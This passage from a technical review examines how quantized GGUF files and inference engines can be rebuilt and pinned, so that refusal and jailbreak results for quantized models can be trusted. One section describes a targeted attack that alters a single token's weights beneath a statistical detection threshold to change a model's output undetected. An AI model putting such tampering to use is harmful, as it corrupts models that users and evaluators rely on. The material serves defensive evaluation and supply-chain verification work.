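| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, Q8_0 (each) | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

With the card alone, only the 8-bit file of the 7B model matched completely. With the recipe and without fusing, 7 of the 8 files matched on x86 and 5 of 8 on arm64.

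On x86, the missing information was the recipe, meaning the format used for each tensor. The card for a Qwen3.5 file gives only the format name "Q4_K_M", but bartowski had kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others with 5, 6 or 8 bits where the preset would have used a different format. Liu and Tsai repeated the test on the 0.8B model with all 23 formats that bartowski offers, and every file matched with the recipe but none with the format's name alone. For a 4-bit file of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363. A tester who compares two "Q4_K_M" files from different publishers may therefore be comparing different bit widths in some layers. This is easy to check because each file's header lists the formats.

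On arm64, the 4-bit files also needed a build that doesn't fuse multiplications and additions. The two 8-bit files that still didn't match there each had one tensor containing blocks of all-zero weights. Computing the codes for such a block requires dividing zero by zero, and the two types of processor round the result differently. The stored bytes differ, but the restored weights are zero in both the published and rebuilt versions, so this doesn't affect the model.

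The 4-bit file of the 7B model never matched. It was made with an older llama.cpp release, in which the quantization code was compiled with the option `-march=native`. This option tells the compiler to use whatever instructions the machine supports, so the result can depend on the exact processor that bartowski used. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor type, compiler and contraction setting, and none reproduced the file. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) has since added a way to leave this option out of llama.cpp builds, because different machines had been producing different versions of the program itself.

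A 1.5-billion-weight model from the same publisher gave a similar result with the older release. Four honest rebuilds produced three different files, none of which matched the published one. Liu and Tsai also checked the step before quantization for this model. They downloaded the developer's files at a fixed commit, converted them to a 16-bit GGUF and got exactly the file that bartowski had published. The 16-bit file was therefore faithful, so the uncertainty lies only in the step from 16 to 4 bits.

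All these rebuilds used the publisher's imatrix. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce the imatrix for the 0.8B model from the same weights and sample text. The token counts of all 186 entries matched, but no entry had exactly the same importance values. The median difference was 0.0055%, yet quantizing with the new imatrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. For an exact rebuild, the publisher therefore has to supply the imatrix file, preferably with its hash, and not just name the sample text.

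### Why a near match isn't enough

Since untampered files can differ slightly from a rebuild, a tester might accept any published file that is close enough to one. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering could go undetected this way. In the 4-bit version of the 1.5B model, they moved the codes of randomly chosen weights up or down by one. The median change was about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as large as the changes from fusing. They could therefore distinguish tampering from fusing by counting the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations, provided the tampering affected at least 0.2% of the weights. Below that level, about 2 million altered weights could be mistaken for ordinary variation between computers.

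A deliberate attacker would choose which weights to change. In another test, Liu and Tsai edited only the weights that represent one token, and kept each change below the threshold. After the prompt "the opposite of hot is", the altered model's most probable next token was "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts, and none of their statistical checks would have caught it. The same method could presumably make a model more likely to open a reply with "Sure", although they didn't test this. An exact comparison would catch the attack, because changing even one code changes the hash.

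It is also tempting to save time by rebuilding a random part of the file. If an attacker has changed *m* of *N* superblocks and the tester rebuilds *k* of them, the probability of finding at least one changed superblock is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 of them have changed, the tester must rebuild roughly 810,000 for a 95% chance of detection. If only one has changed, *P* is simply *k*/*N*, and the tester must rebuild 95% of the file. Spot checks are therefore weakest against small, targeted changes.

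Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a list of all their inputs, including the imatrix's hash and the build environment. Independent parties would then rebuild the file and publish whether it matched, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to. ggufpacker already does part of this for files that were quantized without fusing. None of the signing and provenance standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires both the imatrix and enough detail for others to recreate the build environment. Even with such a system, a file converted faithfully from malicious weights would pass every check.

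### What an evaluator can do

The cleanest solution for a safety comparison is to make the quantized file oneself:

1. Download the developer's weights at a full commit hash.
2. Convert them to a 16-bit GGUF file with a recorded llama.cpp release, and save the file's SHA-256.
3. Quantize this file, and record the command, compiler, processor type and contraction setting. If there is an imatrix, keep it and its hash.
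4. Save the SHA-256 of the result.

The 16-bit file from step 2 can serve as the same-engine baseline. Both arms then share source weights, a tokenizer and a chat template, which rules out an outdated or altered original as the cause of a difference. Turning off fusing makes it much easier for another laboratory with a different processor to rebuild the file, though the comparison doesn't require it.

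The disadvantage of rebuilding is that hardly anyone else uses the tester's file. A popular download with the same label may have a different recipe, imatrix or chat template, and its refusal rate may differ. To find out how safe the popular file is, a tester has to test it directly, record its SHA-256 and say that they don't know how it was made. The result could read: "The file with this hash refused 3 percentage points less often than the developer's weights in the same engine. We don't know how the publisher made it." This is a valid finding about the file, but it doesn't show that quantization caused the drop.

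The tester can narrow down the cause if the repository also contains a full-precision GGUF file, as 111 of the 198 in the census do. If that file refuses as often as the developer's weights and the 4-bit file doesn't, the publisher probably didn't start from the wrong model. The tester can't be certain, because nothing proves that the publisher made the 4-bit file from the full-precision one.

A tester can prove that a 4-bit file came from the publisher's full-precision weights by rebuilding it and getting the same tensors. This requires the publisher's full-precision file, imatrix and llama.cpp release, and the tester can read the quantization recipe from the 4-bit file's header. For recent releases, an x86 machine is the best one to try first. If any tensors differ, the result is weak evidence of tampering, because an unusual compiler could explain the difference just as well.

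Rebuilding is easier when developers make the GGUF files themselves and document how. IBM, for example, converts its Granite models in public GitHub workflows and names the llama.cpp release it uses (b9850 for Granite 4.2). But even a file that anyone can rebuild may not work properly, because a faulty quantizer produces the same faulty file every time.

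## Ollama's non-functional low-bit files and the search for their cause

Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 305 files from Ollama's official model library on programming tasks and found seven that failed almost all of them. In the first version of the study, Patodiya attributed the failures to faulty conversion. For the revised version, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' weights and got exactly the same tensors each time, so faulty conversion did not explain why those five failed.

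The study measures capability and includes no harmful requests or refusal rates. Patodiya's method of tracing the failures to a cause is still useful here, because a safety tester who sees a quantized model's refusal rate collapse has the same possible causes to check: the file, the quantization recipe, the model, the chat template and the engine.

### Tags and digests in Ollama's library

The Ollama tag `qwen2.5-coder:3b-instruct-q2_K` refers to the 3-billion-weight version of Alibaba's coding model, quantized with llama.cpp's Q2_K preset. Like a branch on Hugging Face, a tag can later point to different files. Each tag points to a manifest that lists the weights, chat template, system prompt and other components, each with its SHA-256 digest. The manifest's own digest therefore identifies the exact version of every component.

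Ollama's web page for the tag *qwen2.5-coder:3b-instruct-q2_K* shows only the first 12 digits of a component's digest, such as 66b9ea09bd5b for the 68-byte system prompt. Those are enough to notice a change, but a test report should give all 64 digits.

According to Patodiya, the library's pages don't describe the quantization recipe or mention whether anyone tested the file. Some individual uploaders disclose more. In the readme for a 2-bit build of the same model, *mannix/ qwen2.5-coder:3b-iq2_xxs*, mannix names the text file used to compute the importance matrix. But Liu and Tsai found that the text's name isn't enough for an exact rebuild.

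### The census and its pinned setup

Patodiya took every official tag in 15 model lines that was suitable for coding, followed instructions, named its quantization level and was no larger than 8 gigabytes. Of these 305 files, 291 were quantized and 14 were at 16 bits. Another 22 files came from popular Hugging Face repositories. The setup was as follows:

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Engine for all test runs | Ollama 0.32.6, which includes llama.cpp commit 96278e3 |
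| Software for the rebuilds | llama.cpp v0.7.0, commit 620d222 |
| Original weights | Fixed revisions of the developers' repositories |
| Decoding | Greedy, seed 42, context of 2,048 tokens, at most 768 new tokens |
| Hardware | NVIDIA RTX 4090; an Apple M2 for a second test of five failing files |
| Scoring | EvalPlus 0.3.1, which runs the generated programs against a set of tests |

To check the setup, Patodiya repeated 15 tasks with 15 of the tags on a second machine with an RTX 4090, using the same Ollama build and task order. All 225 answers matched byte for byte, so random variation between runs was unlikely to explain why two files gave different answers in this setup.

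The engine version needed pinning because an update can break a model whose file hasn't changed. In the forum thread *Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken*, a user describes replies that stopped midway after an Ollama update. Going back to version 0.24.0 fixed the problem.

Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy tasks from HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. A file was flagged if it solved at most 2 of the 15 while the median for the same model at 6, 8 or 16 bits was at least 8. Patodiya then tested the flagged files on all 164 tasks and classified them as non-functional if they solved fewer than 10%.

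| Model | Failing tags | Solved, of 164 | Result of the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q2_K, q3_K_S, q3_K_M, q3_K_L | 0 each | All tensors match |
| Phi-3.5-mini | q2_K | 0 | All tensors match |
| Llama-3.2-1B | q3_K_S and one other low-bit tag | 6 and 0 | Not attempted, because access to the weights requires accepting a licence |

All seven non-functional files are low-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights. The census included 48 such files, so about one in seven failed, while none of the other 257 files did. But the seven come from only three models, and files of one model tend to fail together, so the share of affected models, 3 of 35, is probably a better guide to how common the problem is.

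The short screen doesn't seem to have missed many non-functional files. Patodiya ran other tasks on a sample of 66 files that had passed it, and none was non-functional.

### How the first diagnosis went wrong

In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared each failing file with another publisher's file of the same model at the same quantization level. If the other file worked, Ollama's looked defective. Patodiya reported five official files as defective conversions on this basis.

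The compared files differed in both publisher and quantization recipe. The files from bartowski were made with an imatrix, but Ollama's were not. Qwen's own files were labeled "AWQ", the name of another method that uses sample activations to protect important weights. A reader on GitHub suggested that this calibration, rather than a conversion error, might explain the difference.

Patodiya tested the idea with what the revised study calls a recipe-matched rebuild:

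1. Read the failing file's metadata to find its recipe. None of the files had a record of an imatrix.
2. Download the developer's original weights at a fixed revision, convert them to GGUF and quantize them at the same level without an imatrix.
3. Compare the type, shape and bytes of every tensor in the two files.
4. Run the rebuild on the same tasks.

If the rebuild works and the published file doesn't, the published file is defective. Patodiya wrote down the threshold for this verdict before making any rebuilds. The rebuild had to solve at least 5 of the 15 tasks and at least 4 more than the published file. If both fail, the fault must lie elsewhere, and a further rebuild with an imatrix shows whether calibration would have helped.

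All five rebuilds matched the published files in every tensor and failed in the same way. The match also confirmed that Ollama hadn't used an imatrix, which would almost certainly have changed some of the stored numbers. The missing imatrix record alone was weak evidence, since llama.cpp can leave it out even when an imatrix is used.

Patodiya nearly missed the match because the first script hashed the tensors in the order they appeared in each file. The rebuilds contained the same tensors as the published versions but in a different order, so the script reported every rebuild as different. After a mismatch, it therefore makes sense to rule out harmless causes, such as tensor order and metadata, before suspecting the publisher.

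### What calibration changed

An imatrix matters most at low bit widths, where the possible values are far apart and any scale makes some weights inaccurate. As a simplified example of how it can help, suppose a block has only two weights, 0.30 and 0.50, and each code can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The model multiplies the first weight by inputs of around 20 and the second by inputs of around 1.

| Scale | Restored weights | Sum of squared weight errors | Error in the products |
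|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 |

A program that uses only the weights chooses 0.25, because the restored weights are closer to the originals. An imatrix records that the first weight is multiplied by much larger inputs, so a program that uses one chooses 0.30, which makes the error in the model's computation ten times smaller. At 4 bits and above, the candidates restore the weights more accurately, so a poor choice does less harm.

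To measure the effect of an imatrix on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Patodiya made pairs of files, one with an imatrix and one without, from the same weights with the same llama.cpp commit and the same format for each tensor. At three of the four failing levels, the imatrix raised the score from 0 to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks (46% to 69%). Since nothing else differed, the missing imatrix explains the total failure at these levels. It doesn't account for all of the loss, because even the files with an imatrix scored below Ollama's 4-bit file of the same model, which solves 80%.

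The evidence for Phi-3.5-mini is weaker. An imatrix raised its score on the short tasks from 4 to 9 out of 15, and the full benchmark results are consistent with this improvement.

However, the uncalibrated recipe left Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family, working. The 0.5B version doesn't help settle whether size matters, because its "low-bit" files store many tensors at 4 bits. This is probably because the rows of its matrices don't divide evenly into llama.cpp's superblocks of 256 weights. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, a newsletter article, reports a similar contrast between much larger models: broadly the same approach worked very well for Qwen3.5 but badly damaged MiniMax M2.5. A recipe that preserves one model's refusals may therefore ruin another's, so each combination of recipe and model needs its own test.

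Patodiya's calibrated Q2_K builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solve about two thirds of HumanEval+, so 2-bit storage doesn't necessarily make this model unusable. Without the matched pairs, though, it is easy to blame the bit width. SynConfRoute, an earlier study that Patodiya cites, ran the model at q2_K through Ollama, measured 0% on a code-completion test and attributed the result to the low precision. It used the same tag, but nobody has confirmed that it used the same file.

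### Missing pre-tokenizers and chat templates

All 12 official tags of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B did badly at every precision, solving between 1 and 6 of the 15 short tasks. The 16-bit file solved 16 of the full 164, or about 10%, whereas the model's developers report 65.2% on the original HumanEval with their own prompt. The screen compares each file with its high-precision versions, which also did badly here, so it couldn't identify these files as broken, and they aren't among the seven.

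The files lack a piece of metadata, which may have contributed to the failure. In many tokenizers, a pre-tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces such as words, numbers and spaces, and the tokenizer then builds tokens within each piece. The cutting rules vary between models, so one might keep "2024" together while another splits it into "202" and "4".

In April 2024, llama.cpp's lead developer added a GGUF field that specifies the correct BPE pre-processing rule (ggerganov, 2024, *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*). The change also made the warning about older files more prominent. Without the field, llama.cpp falls back on a generic rule. The model still gets a readable prompt, but some tokens differ from those it would have seen in training.

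Patodiya found that 26 of the 305 official files still had no such field in August 2026. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the generic rule changed 6% to 8% of the prompt tokens, mostly indentation and spacing. Indentation matters in Python, and 59% of the group's answers weren't valid code, compared with 2.4% for the rest of the official library, excluding the seven suspects. About half of the group's invalid answers failed because of indentation errors. But Patodiya left the cause open because the other 14 files without the field, from two larger models, worked.

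Running the 16-bit baseline in the same engine wouldn't reveal a tokenizer fault like this, because the 16-bit and 4-bit models would both receive the wrong tokens. If the tester instead ran the original in Transformers with the correct tokenizer, they might blame quantization for the whole gap. Comparing the token IDs each model receives with those from the developer's tokenizer would catch the fault in both cases.

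The chat template can differ even when the weights are identical. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found that Ollama gave the wrong template to Gemma 4 files it downloaded from several Hugging Face publishers. Ollama's official version didn't have the problem, apparently because Ollama formats its prompts with code written for that model.

Two community files of a DeepSeek coding model have no template. In an earlier version of the study, when given the same template on both machines, they did badly on the NVIDIA card but solved 13 and 15 of the 15 tasks on the Apple machine. With no template on the NVIDIA card, they solved 6 and 4, and most answers ran to the length cap. Patodiya suspected an interaction between the old files and one type of GPU software. The revised version tests the pair separately under two templates, so the earlier explanation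 is best treated as provisional.

### A fault in the scoring

The census scorer marked one task, HumanEval/15, as failed for every file, even though most answers contained the standard solution. Its tests are slow and could exceed the time limit when the scorer ran many evaluations in parallel.

Patodiya reran the tests for every failed task one at a time. HumanEval/15 then passed for 275 of the 305 official files, and the first stage of the screen flagged 39 files instead of 50. The seven suspects stayed the same. No result changed in a 3% sample of the tasks that had originally passed.

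This fault affected every file alike, so it did little harm to comparisons between them. But if Patodiya had scored the 16-bit files on an idle machine and the 4-bit files on a busy one, the extra timeouts would have looked like quantization damage. A safety test has the same weakness if its judge can time out and the script counts a missing label as a refusal or as compliance.

### How a broken build can pass for a safety result

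The five failing files that Patodiya downloaded again in October 2026 were still byte-identical to the August copies. An outside reader also reproduced one of the failures on a computer without a GPU, using a newer version of Ollama. A tester could therefore match the hashes, repeat the run and even rebuild the file, and still be testing a model that doesn't work.

The broken files also produce text at normal speed without crashing, so the failure isn't obvious from the way the program runs. An earlier version of the study describes some of the output as fluent but wrong. In a safety test, the judge would decide how to classify such output.

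Suppose the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 20, while a broken build answers all 100 with nonsense. A keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I can't" finds no refusals in the nonsense, so the measured refusal rate falls from 80% to 0% and quantization seems to have removed the model's safety training. A judge that looks for usable harmful content finds none either, so the attack success rate falls from 20% to 0% and quantization seems to have made the model safer. The exact McNemar test gives a tiny *p* in both cases because, within each measure, all the changes go in the same direction.

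A short capability test on both arms prevents this mistake. Patodiya's screen takes about 30 seconds of generation per file and flags all seven failures. Comparing each file's perplexity with that of the 16-bit version also caught the five failures for which Patodiya measured perplexity. Patodiya recommends that registries run such checks before publishing a low-bit file. Some publishers already do something similar, such as IBM, which added acceptance tests for its language models with Granite 4.0.

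Such a screen can miss milder damage. A build that gave nonsense replies 10% of the time could easily pass 15 simple coding tasks. Under the keyword rule, its refusal rate would drop from 80% to about 72%, which looks like a modest, believable loss of safety. To find the cause, the tester needs to label incoherent replies separately and read the replies that changed.

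## The same weights in six inference programs

Patodiya ran every file in one version of Ollama, so the engine couldn't explain why some files did worse than others. Pape and colleagues instead kept the weights the same and ran them in five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. One model solved 78% of a set of maths problems in Transformers but only 62% in Ollama. A gap that large could easily be mistaken for quantization damage, although all the weights were 16-bit.

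### The setup

Pape and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 30 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B are ordinary chat models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The main benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

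| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Weights | fp16, as a 16-bit GGUF file for llama.cpp and Ollama |
| Prompts | Chat template applied outside the engine |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, at most 2,048 new tokens, or 32,768 for reasoning models |
| Batch size | One prompt at a time |
| Software | One Docker container with Ubuntu 22.04 and Python 3.12, and a fixed version of each engine |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 |
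| Repeats | Twelve runs with different seeds |

A Docker container packages programs together with the libraries they need, so that they run in the same software environment on any machine.

### Scores and individual answers

On GSM8K, the engine made almost no difference to some models and a large difference to others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Transformers | vLLM | SGLang | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama |
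|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83 | 90.47 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.75 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.74 | 91.72 | 91.74 | 91.74 | 91.79 | 91.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23 | 83.85 | 84.23 | 84.15 | 84.53 | 74.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.47 | 78.32 | 78.24 | 78.24 | 73.54 | 61.87 |

The largest gap in the main tests is 16.6 points, for DeepSeek, and it comes from one program. The four programs other than Ollama and LMDeploy agree to within a quarter of a point. On GPQA, every model had a gap of 3 to 9 points, but each question there is worth half a point.

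Comparing only the scores understates how many answers changed. DeepSeek's final answers in Ollama and Transformers differed on 361 GSM8K problems (27.37%), but the number of correct answers fell by only 219. Some changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong, and some wrong answers changed to different wrong answers. The text can also diverge very early. On GPQA, Llama's replies in Ollama had diverged from the reference by about the twelfth token.

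Repeating a run would not have exposed any of this. In most cases, all twelve runs of a model in one engine got the same GSM8K score, so a tester who used only Ollama would have seen 61.87% twelve times and might have taken it for a very reliable measurement of the model. The gap also appeared on an L40 GPU instead of an H100 (17.2 points) and at a temperature of 0.7 instead of with greedy decoding (16.3 points).

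In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as in Transformers. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where DeepSeek scored higher than Qwen3 4B (35.86% to 35.35%), but lower in Transformers (33.33% to 35.86%). A model and its quantized copy usually score only a few points apart, so changing the engine could also reverse their order.

### Attack success rates

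Pape and colleagues also ran two of the models on JailbreakBench in all six programs. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Transformers | vLLM | SGLang | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 51.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 42.9 |

A tester who ran the original DeepSeek model in vLLM and a 4-bit copy in Ollama could therefore find the copy 8.9 points less vulnerable even if rounding had no effect.

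Llama's rate didn't change between engines, so the 8.9 points aren't a general margin of error for switching them. Llama resisted nearly every attack, so it presumably had few prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance, while DeepSeek complied about half the time and probably had many such prompts.

DeepSeek's low rate in Ollama may reflect worse reasoning rather than more refusals. It lost 16.6 points on maths there, and a model that reasons badly may also fail to produce a usable harmful answer. Without Ollama, the range shrinks to 4.7 points.

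Chance could also explain part of the range. If each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests counted once, there were about nine more successes in vLLM than in Ollama. If nine prompts succeeded only in vLLM and none only in Ollama, the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.004. If 20 succeeded only in vLLM and 11 only in Ollama, *p* is 0.15. Determining which case is closer to the truth requires the labels of the individual replies.

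The judge may have added noise. DeepSeek's scores on maths, science and programming were the same in all twelve runs, but its attack success rates had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.3 points. Its SimpleQA scores also varied, and a language model usually grades that benchmark. The variation in attack success rates therefore probably came from the judge's labels rather than from DeepSeek's replies.

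Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) gives an even larger gap for Llama 3.2 1B. The model scored 0.86 on a mix of safety tests as a 4-bit file in Ollama and 0.63 at fp16 in vLLM, but the two setups also differed in weight format and chat template.

### Two defaults that lower scores

Pape and colleagues looked for the causes by changing one engine feature at a time and repeating the GSM8K and GPQA tests with three models. The largest effects came from two default settings that a tester can correct.

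One problem was an extra token at the start of the prompt. Many models expect each input to begin with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which their chat templates supply. Ollama added a second BOS token even when Pape and colleagues had already applied the template and set `raw=True`, which is supposed to pass the prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy did the same with DeepSeek. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use a BOS token.

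The other was Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1, which is meant to stop a model from repeating itself. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The penalty lowers the logits of recent tokens by dividing positive logits by 1.1 and multiplying negative ones by 1.1.

Suppose a model has just written "12 × 4 = 48" and must repeat the 48 in the next line. It gives "48" a logit of 20.0 and "46" a logit of 18.5. A repetition penalty of 1.1 reduces the logit for "48" to 18.2, so the engine writes "46" and the rest of the calculation is wrong. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help, because the engine applies the penalty before it picks a token. The penalty could change a refusal in the same way if the refusal's first word has already appeared in the prompt.

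The table shows how much each correction gained, in percentage points:

| Model and engine | Correction | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | Remove the extra BOS token | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | Turn off the repetition penalty | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| DeepSeek, Ollama | Remove the extra BOS token | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| DeepSeek, Ollama | Turn off the repetition penalty | +11.67 | +1.52 |
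| DeepSeek, LMDeploy | Remove the extra BOS token | +4.70 | 0.00 |

For Llama on GSM8K, the gains from changing Ollama's two defaults separately add up to 10.0 points, close to the 9.9 points by which Ollama trailed Transformers. For DeepSeek, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap of 16.6. The effects of the two defaults therefore probably overlap, so a tester who measures each one separately can't simply add the results.

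Pape and colleagues didn't repeat these corrections on JailbreakBench, so it is unclear how much of the difference in attack success rates comes from the defaults.

The reference program can also have hidden defaults. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared Transformers, vLLM, Ollama and two other ways of running a model on three chat models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. With greedy decoding, vLLM matched Transformers almost perfectly on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. On Qwen2.5, the two programs' scores differed by an average of 2.5 points, and significantly on 10 of 11 measures.

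They attribute this to vLLM's own arithmetic routines. Their list of default settings suggests another explanation. These are the defaults for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Setting | Transformers | vLLM 0.8.5 | Ollama 0.31.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximum new tokens | 20 | 16 | Unlimited |

Qwen's developers set a repetition penalty of 1.1 in the model's configuration, and Transformers applies it unless the user overrides it. vLLM's default is 1.0, which means no penalty. For the other two models, both programs use 1.0. Masoudian and colleagues list the temperature, seed and length cap as fixed in their greedy test, but not the repetition penalty. Transformers and vLLM may therefore have used different penalties for Qwen, the only model on which they disagreed.

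Two other results fit this explanation. On Qwen, Ollama, which also applies a penalty of 1.1, came closer to Transformers than vLLM did, even though Ollama's software differs more from Transformers. And when Masoudian and colleagues set the penalty to 1.1 in every program, in a test with random sampling, Qwen's average gap on the factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7. Rerunning the greedy test with the same penalty in every program would show whether the explanation is correct.

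The same study shows that even a thin layer of software on top of an engine can change the scores. LangChain, a library for building applications around language models, ran the same copy of Llama 3.2 in Transformers but prepared the prompts differently, and the scores moved by an average of 4.9 points.

### Numerical drift

Some differences remain after a tester matches the prompts and settings, because engines speed up the same arithmetic in different ways. Pape and colleagues traced four sources of these differences.

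Prefix caching saves work when several prompts begin with the same text, as in safety tests, where every request usually follows the same system prompt. The engine processes the shared text once, stores the intermediate results and reuses them. It processes the first request in full but starts later ones from the cache. Splitting a prompt this way changes the order in which the engine adds numbers, so a reply can depend slightly on earlier requests. Both arms of a comparison should therefore use the same order of prompts or run with the cache turned off.

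CUDA graphs save time on NVIDIA GPUs by letting the engine record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it, instead of launching each operation separately. The replayed sequence may use different routines from those the engine would have chosen when launching the operations one at a time.

Tie-breaking matters because rounding to fp16 can make different logits equal. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring fp16 values are 1/64 apart, so logits of 20.001 and 20.006 both become 20. In a tie, PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers, always picks the token with the lower ID. LMDeploy searches for the highest logit in many parallel threads, so its choice between tied tokens depends on thread timing.

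Accumulation precision is the number of bits an engine uses for running totals. llama.cpp and Ollama use 32-bit totals when they add up the products in a matrix multiplication, so they round results differently from an engine that uses 16-bit totals.

Pape and colleagues switched off or patched the first three. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy across models and engines, in percentage points:

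| Change | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off prefix caching | −1.06 to +0.46 | −1.01 to +3.54 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | 0.00 to +0.15 | −1.52 to +1.52 |
| Make LMDeploy break ties as PyTorch does | −0.45 to +0.06 | −3.54 to 0.00 |

The largest of these shifts, 3.54 points, is a net change of seven questions. Individual answers changed even where the score did not. No feature consistently raised or lowered accuracy, so a tester can't correct for drift by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Pape and colleagues also compared the models' internal values layer by layer. They found that small differences built up through the network, with no single faulty layer, until a different token ranked highest.

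A tester can measure drift by running the full-precision model twice in the chosen engine, once with prefix caching and once without. If 3% of the refusal labels change between these runs, then seeing 3% of labels change between the full-precision and 4-bit models is not evidence that quantization had an effect.

### How to pin the program

A record needs at least the engine's release number, because the engine's name alone doesn't identify its exact code, just as "main" doesn't identify a model's exact weights. Ollama also contains a copy of llama.cpp, so a complete record for an Ollama run includes the commit of that copy, as Patodiya's does.

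The commit alone doesn't identify an engine that the tester compiles, because build options also determine which routines go into the program. For instance, one llama.cpp build option makes it use NVIDIA's general matrix library instead of its own code for quantized weights. The build number and commit that llama.cpp prints with `--version` don't include such options, so the tester should keep the full build command.

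Engines written in Python, such as vLLM, depend on dozens of other packages, including PyTorch. Installing the same vLLM release a month later can bring in newer versions of some of them. A file that lists every package with its exact version prevents this, and a container also keeps the system libraries the same.

Container tags, like model names, don't always identify the same files. A tag such as "latest" points to a different image whenever the publisher uploads a new one, and Banterhearts started both vLLM and a second engine from "latest" tags. An image's SHA-256 digest always identifies the same image. A tester can request an image by digest, in the form `name@sha256:...`, and should record the digest even when requesting the image by tag.

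The container doesn't include the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine. Some programs contain GPU code that the driver translates into machine instructions when the program starts, so a driver update can change the arithmetic inside an unchanged container. `nvidia-smi` shows the driver version and the GPU model.

The GPU model affects scores because engines use different routines on different GPUs. When Pape and colleagues moved from the H100 to the L40, Llama's GSM8K score in SGLang fell from 84.23% to 83.62%. Running both arms of a comparison on the same GPU model avoids the problem.

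Every decoding setting needs an explicit value, even if the tester wants it switched off. A setting missing from the script takes the engine's default, which can change with the next release. A greedy test uses a temperature of 0, a repetition penalty of 1.0, presence and frequency penalties of 0, and the same length cap and stop tokens in both arms.

The safest way to keep the prompt identical across engines is to apply the chat template and tokenizer outside the engine and send the resulting token IDs. vLLM and the llama.cpp server both accept lists of IDs, which leaves no text for the engine to modify. Ollama takes text, but it reports each prompt's token count. If that count is one higher than the tokenizer's, Ollama has probably added a BOS token.

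### Different routines for 16-bit and 4-bit weights

Even with all of this pinned, the two arms of a quantization test run different code. An engine contains many GPU routines, called kernels. It uses one kernel to multiply matrices of 16-bit weights and another to unpack and multiply 4-bit weights, and it selects between them when it reads the file. The arithmetic can therefore differ between the arms even when the executable is byte-for-byte identical.

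The 4-bit kernel can also introduce rounding. On CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, llama.cpp usually rounds the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) to 8 bits before multiplying them by 4-bit weights, because integers are faster to multiply. For example, a weight of 0.12 that the file stores as 0.10 might be multiplied by an activation of 3.14, in a block whose largest value is 12.7. There are 127 steps up to that maximum, so each step is 0.1 and the activation is rounded to 3.1.

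| Calculation | Product |
|---|---|
| Original weight and activation | 0.12 × 3.14 = 0.3768 |
| Rounded weight only | 0.10 × 3.14 = 0.3140 |
| Rounded weight and activation | 0.10 × 3.10 = 0.3100 |

Comparing a 4-bit model with its 16-bit original in the same engine measures the combined effect of rounding the weights, any rounding of the activations, and adding numbers in a different order. This combined effect is what matters to someone deciding whether to release the 4-bit file, since users will run it with the 4-bit kernel. But the comparison can't by itself show that the loss of precision in the weights changed the refusal rate. Converting the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and running them through the same kernels as the original removes most of the ambiguity.

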